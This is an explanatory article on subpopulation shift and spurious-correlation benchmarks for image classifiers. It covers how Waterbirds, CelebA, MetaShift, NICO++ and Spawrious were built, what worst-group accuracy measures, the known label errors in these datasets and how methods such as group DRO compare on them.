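# Subpopulation shift and spurious-correlation benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA and their successors

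## What is subpopulation shift, and what does worst-group accuracy measure?

Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of a model's data between training and use. The kinds of example stay the same, but kinds that were rare in training become common, or the reverse. A classifier can score very well on its training mix while failing on a kind of example that made up one percent of it, and the failure may only appear when the mix changes. Researchers study the problem with benchmarks, chiefly sets of labelled images in which they know each image's kind, and score a classifier by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the kind it handles worst.

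### Waterbirds as a running example

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, the best known of these benchmarks, by pasting photographs of birds onto landscapes. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background, either land or water, doesn't affect the correct answer. A property of the input other than its class, such as the background, is called an attribute. The parts of the image that determine its class, here the bird itself, are called core features.

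In Waterbirds, two classes and two backgrounds make four groups of very unequal size in the training set. Of the 4,795 training images, *ExMap* (2024) reports 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The two large groups are usually called the majority groups and the two small ones the minority groups, as in *Just Train Twice* (2021).

A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95.0% of them. It is wrong on the other 240, so its accuracy is 0% for both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The link between background and class is a spurious correlation because it holds for 95% of the training images but may not hold elsewhere. Testing on randomly held-out training images would not expose the problem,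 since the background would predict the class about as well there.

Standard training gives a model little reason to avoid this shortcut. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the name for ordinary training, picks the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's output for input xᵢ gets further from the correct label yᵢ. Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the total weight.

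Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a common image network already trained on another large image collection, on Waterbirds. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on its worst group. The network had therefore fitted the rare training images, but in a way that did not carry over to new ones. When the researchers heavily penalized large parameter values to keep the network from fitting every training image, it no longer fitted the rare ones, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing.

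CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, showed the same pattern. The class is hair colour, blond or not, and the attribute is the sex recorded for the face. Blond men make up about 1% of the data, according to *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In the 2019 experiments, ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. These baselines vary with tuning and with the starting network. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, reported worst-group accuracy for ERM of 69.1% on Waterbirds and 57.6% on CelebA, higher than in 2019 but still far below the averages.

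### From mixtures to the worst group

The formal setting treats a dataset as a mixture. Let P_g be the distribution of images within group g: waterbirds on land, say, in all their variety. The training data are then

P_train = Σ_g α_g P_g,

where the weights α_g are at least zero and add up to one. For Waterbirds they are 0.730 for landbirds on land, 0.220 for waterbirds on water, 0.038 for landbirds on water and 0.012 for waterbirds on land. The test data have the same form with other weights,

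P_test = Σ_g β_g P_g,

and nobody knows β during training. The assumption doing the work here is that each P_g stays fixed. Waterbirds on land may become more common, but they have to look like the waterbirds on land in the training set.

Since β is unknown, a cautious goal is a model that does as well as possible under the worst β anyone could choose. That sounds like a search over infinitely many test distributions, but it reduces to a comparison of four numbers. Write R_g for the model's expected loss on group g. Its expected loss on the test mixture is

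Σ_g β_g R_g,

which is linear in β. A weighted average can never exceed the largest of the numbers in it, so this sum is at most max_g R_g. It reaches that value when β puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. Hence

max_β Σ_g β_g R_g = max_g R_g,

and minimizing the loss under the worst mixture is the same problem as minimizing the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues put it in the language of linear programming: the optimum lies at a vertex, and the vertices of the set of possible weights are the single groups. The argument works for any loss, including the plain error rate, so it covers accuracy too. One wrinkle is that networks train on a smoother loss than the error rate, and the group with the highest training loss need not be the one with the most mistakes.

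Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the accuracies measured separately on each group of the test set. Apart from error due to the finite test sample, a model's accuracy can't fall below this value when only the proportions of those groups change. A model with 60% worst-group accuracy might score anywhere from 60% up to the accuracy of its best group, depending on the mix.

The guarantee covers only the groups that someone has listed. Sagawa and colleagues defend this as a strength. The main alternative is to guard against every distribution within some distance of the training data, and they argue that this can produce overly pessimistic models, built for test distributions that would never occur. Groups let a researcher specify which shifts are plausible, but the score doesn't cover shifts nobody thought of, such as a change of camera or season.

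### The averages reported beside it

Papers nearly always report average accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy, but they calculate the average in more than one way. In slides for a 2020 conference, Sagawa and colleagues reported one ERM network's error in each Waterbirds group, which is enough to calculate the main averages. The table compares that network with the classifier that uses only the background.

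| | Share of training images | Background-only classifier | ERM network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 0% | 79% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 0% | 60% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 100% | 95% |
| Average, training proportions | | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| Average, groups weighted equally | | 50.0% | 83.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 60% |

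The first average weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set to estimate how the model would do if the group proportions did not shift. Waterbirds needs this weighting because its creators gave minority groups a much larger share of the test set than of the training set. Otherwise, the small groups would have had too few test images to measure their accuracy. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) uses the same weighting.

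The second average, which Yang and colleagues call adjusted accuracy, counts each group equally. The 14-point gap in the last column comes entirely from the weight given to the two minority groups, which is 5% in the first average and 50% in the second.

A third convention is to count correct answers over all test images without reweighting, which is how Yang and colleagues define average accuracy. In the Waterbirds test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds but landbirds outnumber waterbirds, so the ERM network above would get roughly 87%, assuming about the same share of waterbirds as in training. Its "average accuracy" is therefore 97%, 87% or 83% depending on the convention, so comparing averages across papers without checking the convention is risky.

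Worst-group accuracy is also incomplete, because it does not measure precision, the share of a model's "waterbird" answers that are correct. Each Waterbirds group contains a single class, so accuracy within a group is a recall, such as the share of waterbirds on land that the model recognizes as waterbirds. Suppose a second classifier were right on 90% of every group. Its worst-group accuracy would be 90%, against 60% for the ERM network. But on images in the training proportions, only about 73% of its "waterbird" answers would be correct, against about 95% for the ERM network, because landbirds are so numerous that a 10% error rate among them produces many false "waterbird" answers. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off among their trained models, where higher worst-group accuracy went with lower precision on the worst class. Which classifier is better depends on how likely the group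 proportions are to change and how much harm a false "waterbird" answer does.

### Groups without a spurious attribute

A group can also be a geographic region rather than a pair of a class and a background. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, includes FMoW, in which a classifier assigns each satellite image to one of 62 types of building or land use. The groups are five world regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. Each region contains many classes. The researchers chose the regions to test whether a model works about equally well everywhere, not because of any known shortcut.

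A standard model reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Part of the loss in accuracy may come from time rather than place, since the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. The training set also has far fewer African images than American ones, but that can't fully explain the regional gap. In the experiments of *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Africa was generally the worst region even though Oceania had even fewer training images. Models often do worse on small groups, but some groups are harder to classify regardless of size.

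### Four types of shift

Waterbirds and FMoW both fit the mixture formula while going wrong for what look like different reasons. Yang and colleagues tried to sort the reasons out by treating an input x as a combination of its core features x_core and its attributes a. Bayes' rule says that P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x). Replacing x with the pair (x_core, a) and splitting the joint probabilities gives

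P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y).

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which is assumed to be the same in training and testing. The second is the influence of the attribute, and the third is how common the class is. Either of the last two can introduce bias.

The Waterbirds counts show how strong the second factor can be. If a network has not yet learned anything about birds, the core features drop out of the formula, and the probability of "waterbird" starts at 23.2%, the share of waterbirds in the training images. A water background is 3.7 times as common among waterbirds as in the training set as a whole, which raises that 23.2% to 85%. A land background is 0.07 times as common, which lowers the 23.2% to 1.6%.

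At the other extreme, if the core features fully determined the class, knowing the class would add no information beyond them, so the second factor would equal one for the correct class and the background would drop out of the formula. The formula on its own therefore does not predict a failure on Waterbirds, where the bird does in principle determine the class. The attribute does harm to the extent that the network has learned the core features poorly.

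Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic types of shift.

A spurious correlation is present when an attribute is much more common with one class than it is overall in the training data, and this link disappears at test time. Waterbirds, where the attribute is the background, is an extreme case. The normalized mutual information between attribute and class, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, is 0.67 for Waterbirds and only 0.11 for CelebA.

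Attribute imbalance means that one value of an attribute is much rarer than another within the same class. The example in Yang and colleagues' benchmark is MultiNLI, a text dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is the presence of a negation word such as "never", which only about 7% of the examples contain. Sagawa and colleagues had presented the same dataset as a case of spurious correlation, because negation words tend to go with contradictions. Both descriptions fit, but Yang and colleagues judged that the rarity of negation matters more, because the correlation score is only 0.04.

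Class imbalance affects the last factor, P(y). In MIMICNotes, where a model predicts from clinical notes whether a hospital patient will die, about nine in ten patients belong to the same class. A model trained on such data tends to predict the more common class, whatever the patient's attributes.

In attribute generalization, some attributes are missing from the training data but appear at test time, so some α_g is zero. To create this case, Yang and colleagues took NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 classes in contexts such as grass, rock and water, and removed from training every combination of class and context with fewer than 75 images. Koh and colleagues reserve the term "subpopulation shift" for cases where every test group also appears in training, and classify entirely new groups as domain generalization.

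Real datasets usually mix these types. Yang and colleagues find three in Waterbirds, where backgrounds correlate with classes, water backgrounds are scarce, and so are waterbirds. This makes improvements in worst-group accuracy hard to interpret, because a method can raise the score by correcting only the easiest problem. In their experiments, sampling the two classes equally often during training, without using attribute information, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 74.1%. On Waterbirds, the same change raised it from 69.1% to 70.0%, well within the noise.

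## How were Waterbirds and CelebA built, and how realistic are they?

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by combining two existing image collections, which let them choose how often each kind of bird appeared on each background. For CelebA, they took an existing collection of faces and used one of its labels as the class and another as the attribute, so the group sizes depended on the existing data.

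### Assembling Waterbirds

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a species label and a segmentation mask, which marks the bird's pixels. The landscapes come from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by scene type.

Sagawa and colleagues first sorted the 200 species into two classes using a list of names. They labeled a species a waterbird if it was a seabird (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin or tern) or a waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot or Pacific loon), and a landbird otherwise. The ringed kingfisher is therefore a landbird even though it lives on fish, so the classes don't quite match what a birdwatcher would mean by the words.

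They then used the masks to cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a background of either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 1,113 training waterbirds.

CUB has official training and test sets, which Sagawa and colleagues kept. They set aside a random 20% of the training photographs as a validation set, used to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. In the validation and test sets, they split each class evenly between land and water. Under the 95% rule, the test set would have had about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642.

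Few real projects could balance the backgrounds in their validation data as Waterbirds does. A practitioner would usually split off part of the skewed training data, which on Waterbirds would leave about 13 waterbirds on land for tuning, compared with 133 in the actual validation set. Sagawa and colleagues pointed this out and expected tuning on a skewed set to be harder and noisier. They balanced the set so that they could compare training methods at stable settings.

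Rudner and colleagues note that existing methods have used validation data to raise worst-group accuracy, treating it as the small labelled sample that a practitioner might have. But because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced, it has more than twice as many examples of the rare group, waterbirds on land, as the training set.

Sagawa and colleagues released the finished images, and their code repository, *group DRO*, includes the script that generated them, which can also make variants with other backgrounds or group sizes. Running the script with a different random seed produces a different dataset, because it randomly chooses which photographs go into the validation set, which birds get the unusual background and which landscape goes behind each bird. Even when the group sizes are identical, the 56 waterbirds on land can be different birds. With a group that small, the choice of birds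 may well affect the score, so a score from a regenerated copy isn't strictly comparable with one from the released copy.

### The CelebA task

The portraits in CelebA come with yes-or-no labels for features such as eyeglasses or smiling. Sagawa and colleagues made the "blond hair" label the class and the "male" label the attribute, and kept the official training, validation and test split. Unlike the Waterbirds images, the portraits are not composites. The 162,770 training images show 71,629 women without blond hair, 66,874 men without blond hair, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.

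The table gives the validation and test group sizes. The CelebA counts come from *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025), and the Waterbirds counts come from the distributed copy.

| | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | | |
| Landbirds on land | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 466 | 2,255 |
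| Waterbirds on land | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 1,199 | 5,794 |
| **CelebA** | | |
| Women without blond hair | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Men without blond hair | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 182 | 180 |
| Total | 19,867 | 19,962 |

The CelebA test set barely shifts from the training set. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images and 0.90% of the test images. Rudner and colleagues describe the blond class as a larger fraction of the test set than of the training set, but it is smaller, at 13.3% versus 14.9%. The worst-group score on CelebA therefore estimates how the classifier would do if blond men became common. With Waterbirds, the researchers could make the rare group common in the test set.

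Sex in CelebA also predicts the class far less well than the background does in Waterbirds. In the CelebA training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the best guess from sex alone is "not blond" for both men and women, which is right 85% of the time. Sex can therefore improve a network's predictions only in combination with evidence from the hair. Presumably the network leans towards "not blond" when the hair is hard to judge and the face is a man's. This is closer to how shortcuts work in ordinary data, where an attribute rarely predicts the class well on its own.

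### Pasted birds and wrong labels

Most Waterbirds images are obviously artificial. The light on the bird comes from a different scene than the background, and the script can put an albatross in a bamboo forest. Traces of the pasting should not help a network guess the class, though, because every image in both classes is a composite. The narrow range of backgrounds is probably a bigger departure from reality. There are only four types of scene, with no beaches, city parks or open skies. The researchers also chose the 95% figure themselves, rather than estimating how often people photograph birds in each habitat.

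Even within those four types, the backgrounds don't always fit the design. Some landscapes show both land and water, such as a lake with a wooded shore, and others already had birds in them. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) found images labeled "landbird" that contained both a landbird and a waterbird, because the Places photograph already included a bird.

They also found landbirds in the waterbird class and put this down to similar species names. Jo and colleagues name the three species as Western Wood-Pewee, Eastern Towhee and Western Meadowlark, all songbirds. The mistake may have happened because a program searched the species names for "tern", which is on the list of seabirds, and also matched "Western" and "Eastern".

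Neither group of researchers counts the affected images, but CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so three species come to just under 180 images. That is about 1.5% of the dataset, but close to 7% of the 2,663 images labeled "waterbird". A network that recognized all of these birds as landbirds would lose about seven points of accuracy on waterbirds, both on land and on water. The loss might be smaller in practice, because the training set contains the same mistake and a network can learn it.

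Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed the images with extra birds by hand, corrected the species and published the result. On their copy, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported on the original. The difference probably isn't a fair measure of the effect of the corrections, because the two figures come from different training runs, and Yang and colleagues later got 69.1% from ERM on the original images. Comparing methods within the corrected copy is safer. Sagawa and colleagues had proposed group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a training method that minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. On the corrected copy, group DRO scored 89.3%, which is 8.5 points above ERM but a smaller lead than in the 2019 results.

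Jo and colleagues give a cleaner estimate of the effect of the labels alone, since they trained their own method on both versions. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.8% with the original labels and 95.1% with the corrected ones. In the same study, the best methods on the original labels all scored between 90.2% and 90.8%. Correcting the labels of three species therefore changed accuracy by several times the difference between the leading methods.

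Later papers have repeated the error. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) describes a task of telling 36 seabirds from 36 landbirds and counts all three songbirds as seabirds. In October 2026, four years after the correction, the species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marked them as water birds. The name "corrected Waterbirds" also covers more than one dataset. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues changed labels and dropped images, while Jo and colleagues describe only a change of labels. Group DRO scored 89.3% on the first version and 94.1% on the second.

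*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of classifiers for closely related categories, reports that earlier researchers found about 4% of CUB's own species labels to be wrong. These errors should have little effect on Waterbirds, because people who mislabel birds mostly confuse similar species, and a gull labeled as the wrong species of gull is still in the waterbird class.

### One attribute, known in advance

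Both tasks have a single binary attribute, which the researchers know before training. In most real datasets, many properties vary together and nobody has recorded which ones matter.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested group DRO on CelebA without the "male" label. They gave it a related label instead, whether the person is wearing lipstick, and four with no special link to hair colour: eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. Together with the class, these five attributes split the training set into 64 groups, and group DRO was trained to do well on the worst of them. Its worst-group accuracy on the usual four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it had the "male" label and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong penalty on large parameter values.

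So group DRO can work with a label that only approximates the spurious attribute. But this was an easy test, because lipstick correlates closely with recorded sex in photographs of celebrities, and choosing lipstick as the label already requires a good guess at the shortcut. The result is little evidence of how group DRO would handle a shortcut that no available label comes close to describing.

### Changing the birds inside a group

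Worst-group accuracy relies on each group containing the same kind of images in training and test. Waterbirds and CelebA meet this condition almost by construction, since their training and test images come from the same two sources. In an October 2025 study, Jo and colleagues dropped this assumption for the smallest group in each dataset.

In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, in the training set and all seabirds, such as gulls and pelicans, in the test set. Only this minority group changes, so the training set still includes seabirds, but always on water. They also corrected the three mislabelled species. In their version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses and all of those in the test set do. Glasses have no bearing on hair colour, so this change would not affect a classifier that relied on hair.

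They compared five methods that use group labels in training: group DRO, LISA, DFR, PDE and their own extension of group DRO. LISA blends pairs of training images that share a class or an attribute. DFR trains a network in the ordinary way, then refits its last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. PDE starts from a small balanced subset and adds the remaining data step by step. Their extension of group DRO trains the network against small worst-case changes to each image's features and allows larger changes in smaller groups, on the reasoning that a few examples represent their group less reliably. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs for the shifted versions.

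| | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, shifted | CelebA, standard | CelebA, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| DFR | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

Every method lost heavily on CelebA. PDE, which had the best standard score, lost the most, at 34.7 points. DFR lost 30.4, group DRO 29.5 and LISA 28.7, while the new method lost 18.3. Average accuracy would not have revealed these losses, because blond men are such a small part of the data. For group DRO, it fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%.

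On Waterbirds, LISA lost the most, about ten points, followed by PDE with about six. Two methods seem to have improved under the shift, but that is because the shifted version has corrected species labels and the standard version does not. With corrected labels in both, group DRO fell from 94.1% to 91.7% and the new method from 95.1% to 93.7%. The losses of LISA, DFR and PDE are probably larger than the table shows for the same reason, but Jo and colleagues did not run those methods on the corrected standard version.

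The size of these losses is somewhat uncertain for other reasons too. The standard scores for the four older methods come from earlier publications, while Jo and colleagues ran the shifted experiments, so each loss may partly reflect differences in implementation. Glasses are rare among blond men in CelebA, so the shifted score may be based on few faces, and PDE's result had a standard deviation of 11 points across runs. Jo and colleagues also designed both the shift and the method that handles it best. Still, these problems can't fully explain losses of around 30 points in four quite different methods.

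The likely explanation is that the new test sets contain a smaller subgroup with no training examples. In the shifted CelebA, no man with glasses in the training set is blond, so a model can learn that glasses on a man mean he isn't blond, which is wrong for the blond men with glasses in the test set. Group DRO was not given glasses as an attribute, so nothing in its training was designed to prevent this mistake. Jo and colleagues looked at heat maps of the image regions that influenced each decision. In the examples they show, group DRO relied on the face or the glasses, and their own method relied more on the hair. They picked examples that group DRO got wrong and their method got right, so the maps illustrate this explanation but don't test it.

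This kind of change is surely common outside benchmarks. A group is often small in a training set because it was collected in one place or over a short time, and later examples will differ from it. The shift in these experiments is more abrupt than most. In Waterbirds, the minority group's training and test examples share no species, and in CelebA they differ completely in whether the men wear glasses. The results are therefore better read as a stress test than as a forecast of how much accuracy a deployed classifier would lose.

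### Who is blond, and who is male?

Both the class and the attribute in CelebA depend on somebody's judgement of a photograph. Hair colour varies continuously from pale to dark, but the "blond" label is either yes or no. Sagawa and colleagues call the "no" class "dark", and Rudner and colleagues in one place call it "brown", but it also includes grey and red hair.

Labelling mistakes of this kind do the most harm in small groups. As an illustration, if annotators wrongly marked 1% of the men without blond hair as blond, about 675 of the 1,387 images labelled as blond men would be wrong, which is almost half. If they also recorded 1% of the blond women as men, that would add about 230 more. Labels that are 99% accurate overall may therefore be far from good enough for the group that decides the score. In Waterbirds, the equivalent labels come from a species list and from the script that placed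 the background, so a mistake such as the one with the terns is at least systematic, and one person can correct it for everyone.

CelebA's "male" label records an outside annotator's judgment of a face as one of two genders. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue that building a benchmark on this label reinforces views of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. They conclude that researchers should not use CelebA for benchmarking.

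This argument is about acceptability and doesn't depend on CelebA being a poor test. CelebA did well in the same researchers' statistical checks of a range of benchmarks. A defender could reply that the label is only used to find failures. Sagawa and colleagues chose CelebA because classifiers can learn harmful associations with gender and ethnicity, and testing for them requires a record of who belongs to which group. A classifier that fails on blond men treats people unequally, and without the label nobody would see it.

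That reply justifies recording gender somewhere, but it is a weaker defence of this particular label. Researchers could run the same test on a dataset in which people had stated their own gender, without an annotator guessing from a photograph. Researchers who only want a spurious correlation to try a method on don't need the gender label. Sagawa and colleagues' scripts let a user choose a different attribute, though another choice may produce a smaller failure, and the results would not be comparable with years of published scores. Comparability is probably the main reason CelebA is still used. Jo and colleagues, writing a year after the objection, still made it one of their three datasets.

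### What composed images allow

The best argument for a semi-synthetic dataset such as Waterbirds, made by combining real images, is that researchers can set the correlation themselves. Bell and colleagues used this to check a score they had devised to measure how much a spurious correlation adds to a task's difficulty. They generated versions of Waterbirds with increasingly strong links between bird and background, and the score rose with the strength of the link. Adding noise to the background lowered the score because the shortcut became less useful to the network, while adding noise to the bird raised it because the network had less to go on apart from the background. When they removed the correlation, noise on the background no longer lowered the score.

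They also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes in place of water and land, and both datasets scored 1.32. This suggests that the difficulty of Waterbirds doesn't depend on anything peculiar to its four types of scene.

The correlation is harder to change in an existing collection such as CelebA. Bell and colleagues made versions of CelebA with a stronger correlation, but nobody can add blond men who are not in the collection. To make the groups in the training set equal, researchers would have to cut each to 1,387 images, for a total of 5,548, and discard more than 96% of the data. Comparing that set with the full one would then mix the effect of the correlation with the effect of having much less data. In Waterbirds, researchers can move the waterbirds to other backgrounds and keep every bird.

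## How do MetaShift, NICO++, Spawrious and similar image sets create misleading contexts?

Waterbirds gives a classifier misleading contexts by pasting birds onto landscapes, and later datasets use other methods. MetaShift, NICO++ and SpuCoAnimals use photographs that researchers sorted or searched for because they already show an object in different surroundings. Spawrious and Stylized Meta-Album use pictures that neural networks generated or repainted. UrbanCars uses composites with two misleading cues at once. A context usually misleads only because of how many images the researchers put in each group, so one collection can supply both an easy test and a very hard one.

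### Sorting photographs that already have tags

Liang and Zou (2022) built *MetaShift* from Visual Genome, a set of everyday photographs in which annotators had tagged the objects. For each class they made one subset per tag, such as cats with a sink, cats with a fence or cats indoors. After dropping subsets with fewer than 25 images, they had 12,868 subsets across 410 classes, averaging about 200 images each. Most tags name another object in the picture, but 37 describe a general setting, such as "indoor" or "rainy", and 114 describe an attribute, such as a colour.

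The subsets overlap, because a cat near a sink is often near a faucet too. Liang and Zou used the overlap to measure how different two contexts are. For two subsets X and Y of the same class, they calculated

|X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|),

which is 1 when the smaller subset lies wholly inside the larger one and 0 when they share no image. They then treated the subsets as points in a network, linked each pair with a strength equal to this number, and used a standard technique called spectral embedding to give every point coordinates. Strongly linked points end up close together, and the distance d between two points stands for the size of the shift.

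This let them make a task harder in steps. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 400 images, in which the cats always appeared with sofas or beds, and tested only on dogs with shelves. When the training dogs appeared with cabinets and beds (distance d = 0.44), ERM recognized 84.4% of the test dogs. Accuracy fell to 60.5% for training dogs with bags and boxes (0.71), 35.7% for benches and bikes (1.12) and 24.0% for boats and surfboards (1.43). At the largest distance, the network misclassified about three out of four dogs as cats, presumably because furnished rooms in the training images contained only cats. The best of four specialized methods recognized only 34.1% at that distance.

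The group benchmark uses the tags "indoor" and "outdoor". Most training cats are indoors and most training dogs are outdoors, so outdoor cats and indoor dogs are the minority groups. Liang and Zou kept the training set at 1,700 images and set the combined share of the two minority groups to 12%, 6% or 1% (17 images). The test set has 576 images, split evenly between majority and minority. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ERM, group DRO and CDANN, which trains the network to produce features that don't reveal the context.

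| Minority share of training set | 12% | 6% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5% | 70.1% | 56.2% |
| Group DRO | 70.1% | 71.5% | 57.6% |
| CDANN | 75.0% | 70.1% | 62.5% |

Liang and Zou's results only weakly support their conclusion that the specialized methods typically beat ERM on worst-group accuracy. The four methods they tried beat ERM in seven of twelve comparisons, lost four and tied one. If each of the four groups has 144 test images, one image changes a group's accuracy by 0.7 points, so group DRO's lead at 1% is two images. CDANN's lead there is nine images, or about 6 points, and chance alone could move either score by about 4 points. The fall in ERM's accuracy between 6% and 1% is large enough to take seriously.

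A further experiment suggests why the rare images matter so much. Liang and Zou recorded how each training step on one subset of cats or dogs changed the loss on other subsets. Training on indoor cats raised the loss on indoor dogs and vice versa, because they share a setting but differ in class. But images of dogs on sheets helped a mostly outdoor subset of dogs more than images of dogs with trucks did. Liang and Zou suggest that the conflict between indoor cats and indoor dogs pushes the network towards features that still work in other settings.

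The name "MetaShift" refers to more than one task. *Discover and Cure* (2023) uses a version in which the training cats appear with sofas or beds, the training dogs with benches or bikes, and all 460 test animals with shelves. Scores on this version are not comparable with scores on the indoor and outdoor task, because no training image has a shelf, while the indoor and outdoor task only changes the proportions of contexts the network has already seen.

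### Searching for the missing photographs

Sorting existing images finds only the combinations of class and context that people happened to photograph and tag. For *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) instead searched for images of each class in each context. They chose 80 categories, 40 of them animals, and ten contexts that apply to every category, covering nature, season, human surroundings and lighting. Each context includes several related scenes. "Water", for example, covers swimming, being in a pool and being in a river. They also chose ten more contexts separately for each category, such as an action, a colour, a camera angle or an accompanying object.

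They then typed phrases like "dog sitting on grass" into search engines, using more than 32,000 combinations, and downloaded over a million images. Two annotators checked each image and kept it only if both agreed, which left less than a quarter of the images. Most contexts shared across categories have at least 200 images per category, and most contexts specific to one category have at least 50. Pictures that match a search phrase probably show their subject and setting more clearly than ordinary snapshots, so the set may be easier than the photographs a deployed classifier would see.

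Zhang and colleagues also asked what a fair set of contexts should look like, and separated two kinds of change. In covariate shift, the images change. In concept shift, the rule linking images to labels changes. To measure covariate shift between a training and a test context, they take

sup | L_train(h₁, h₂) − L_test(h₁, h₂) |,

where L(h₁, h₂) is the average disagreement between two classifiers on images from a context, and "sup" means the largest value over all pairs of classifiers under consideration. If both contexts hold the same mix of images, any two classifiers disagree equally often in each, and the value is 0. If L is the share of images on which the classifiers disagree and any classifier is allowed, contexts with no image in common score 1. Concept shift is the rate at which the labelling rule of one context disagrees with that of the other. No method can cope with much of it,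 because a picture that counts as class A in training would count as class B in the test. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good benchmark has plenty of covariate shift and little concept shift. A dog on grass and a dog in a river meet that condition, since both are plainly dogs.

The NICO++ collection does not deliberately link any context to a class. The 60-class version that Yang and colleagues used has six contexts, giving 360 possible groups. They left the rarest combinations of class and context out of training, so much of the difficulty comes from combinations a network has never seen, rather than from a single shortcut as in Waterbirds.

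### Generating dogs to order

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) criticized WILDS, NICO and MetaShift for having no explicit spurious correlation. The criticism is fair for the collections as they stand, but less so for MetaShift's indoor and outdoor task. They also thought Waterbirds was nearly solved, since group DRO already reached 90.5% accuracy on its worst group. They wanted a task with more than two classes, balanced class sizes and a correlation that reverses completely.

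Spawrious images come from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model. Each prompt combines one of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, Labrador, corgi) with one of six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain, snow), and varies the fur, pose and time of day. Each combination of breed and background has 3,168 images. The generator sometimes left out the dog, so Lynch and colleagues captioned every image with a second model and kept only those whose caption contained keywords such as "dog". A caption containing "dog" doesn't confirm the breed, so the breed labels depend partly on the generator having followed the prompt.

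They arranged these images in two ways. In a one-to-one correlation, each breed has its own usual background. In the easy version, bulldogs are mostly in the desert, dachshunds in the jungle, Labradors on dirt and corgis in snow, and a few dogs of every breed are on a beach. The usual background accounts for 97% of each breed's images in one half of the training data, which Lynch and colleagues call an environment, and 87% in the other. A method can in principle notice that the link varies and distrust it. At test time, the breeds trade places:

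| | Usual training background | Test background |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Desert | Dirt |
| Dachshund | Jungle | Snow |
| Labrador | Dirt | Desert |
| Corgi | Snow | Jungle |

A classifier that uses only the background would correctly classify more than 90% of the training images and none of the test images.

In a many-to-many correlation, a pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. In the hard version, the training images show bulldogs and dachshunds only on beaches and in snow, and Labradors and corgis only on mountains and in deserts. A network can therefore use the background to narrow the four breeds to two, then learn just enough about dogs to choose between them. It would get every training image right. At test time the pairs swap backgrounds, so the same strategy picks the wrong pair every time and scores zero, however well the network tells a bulldog from a dachshund.

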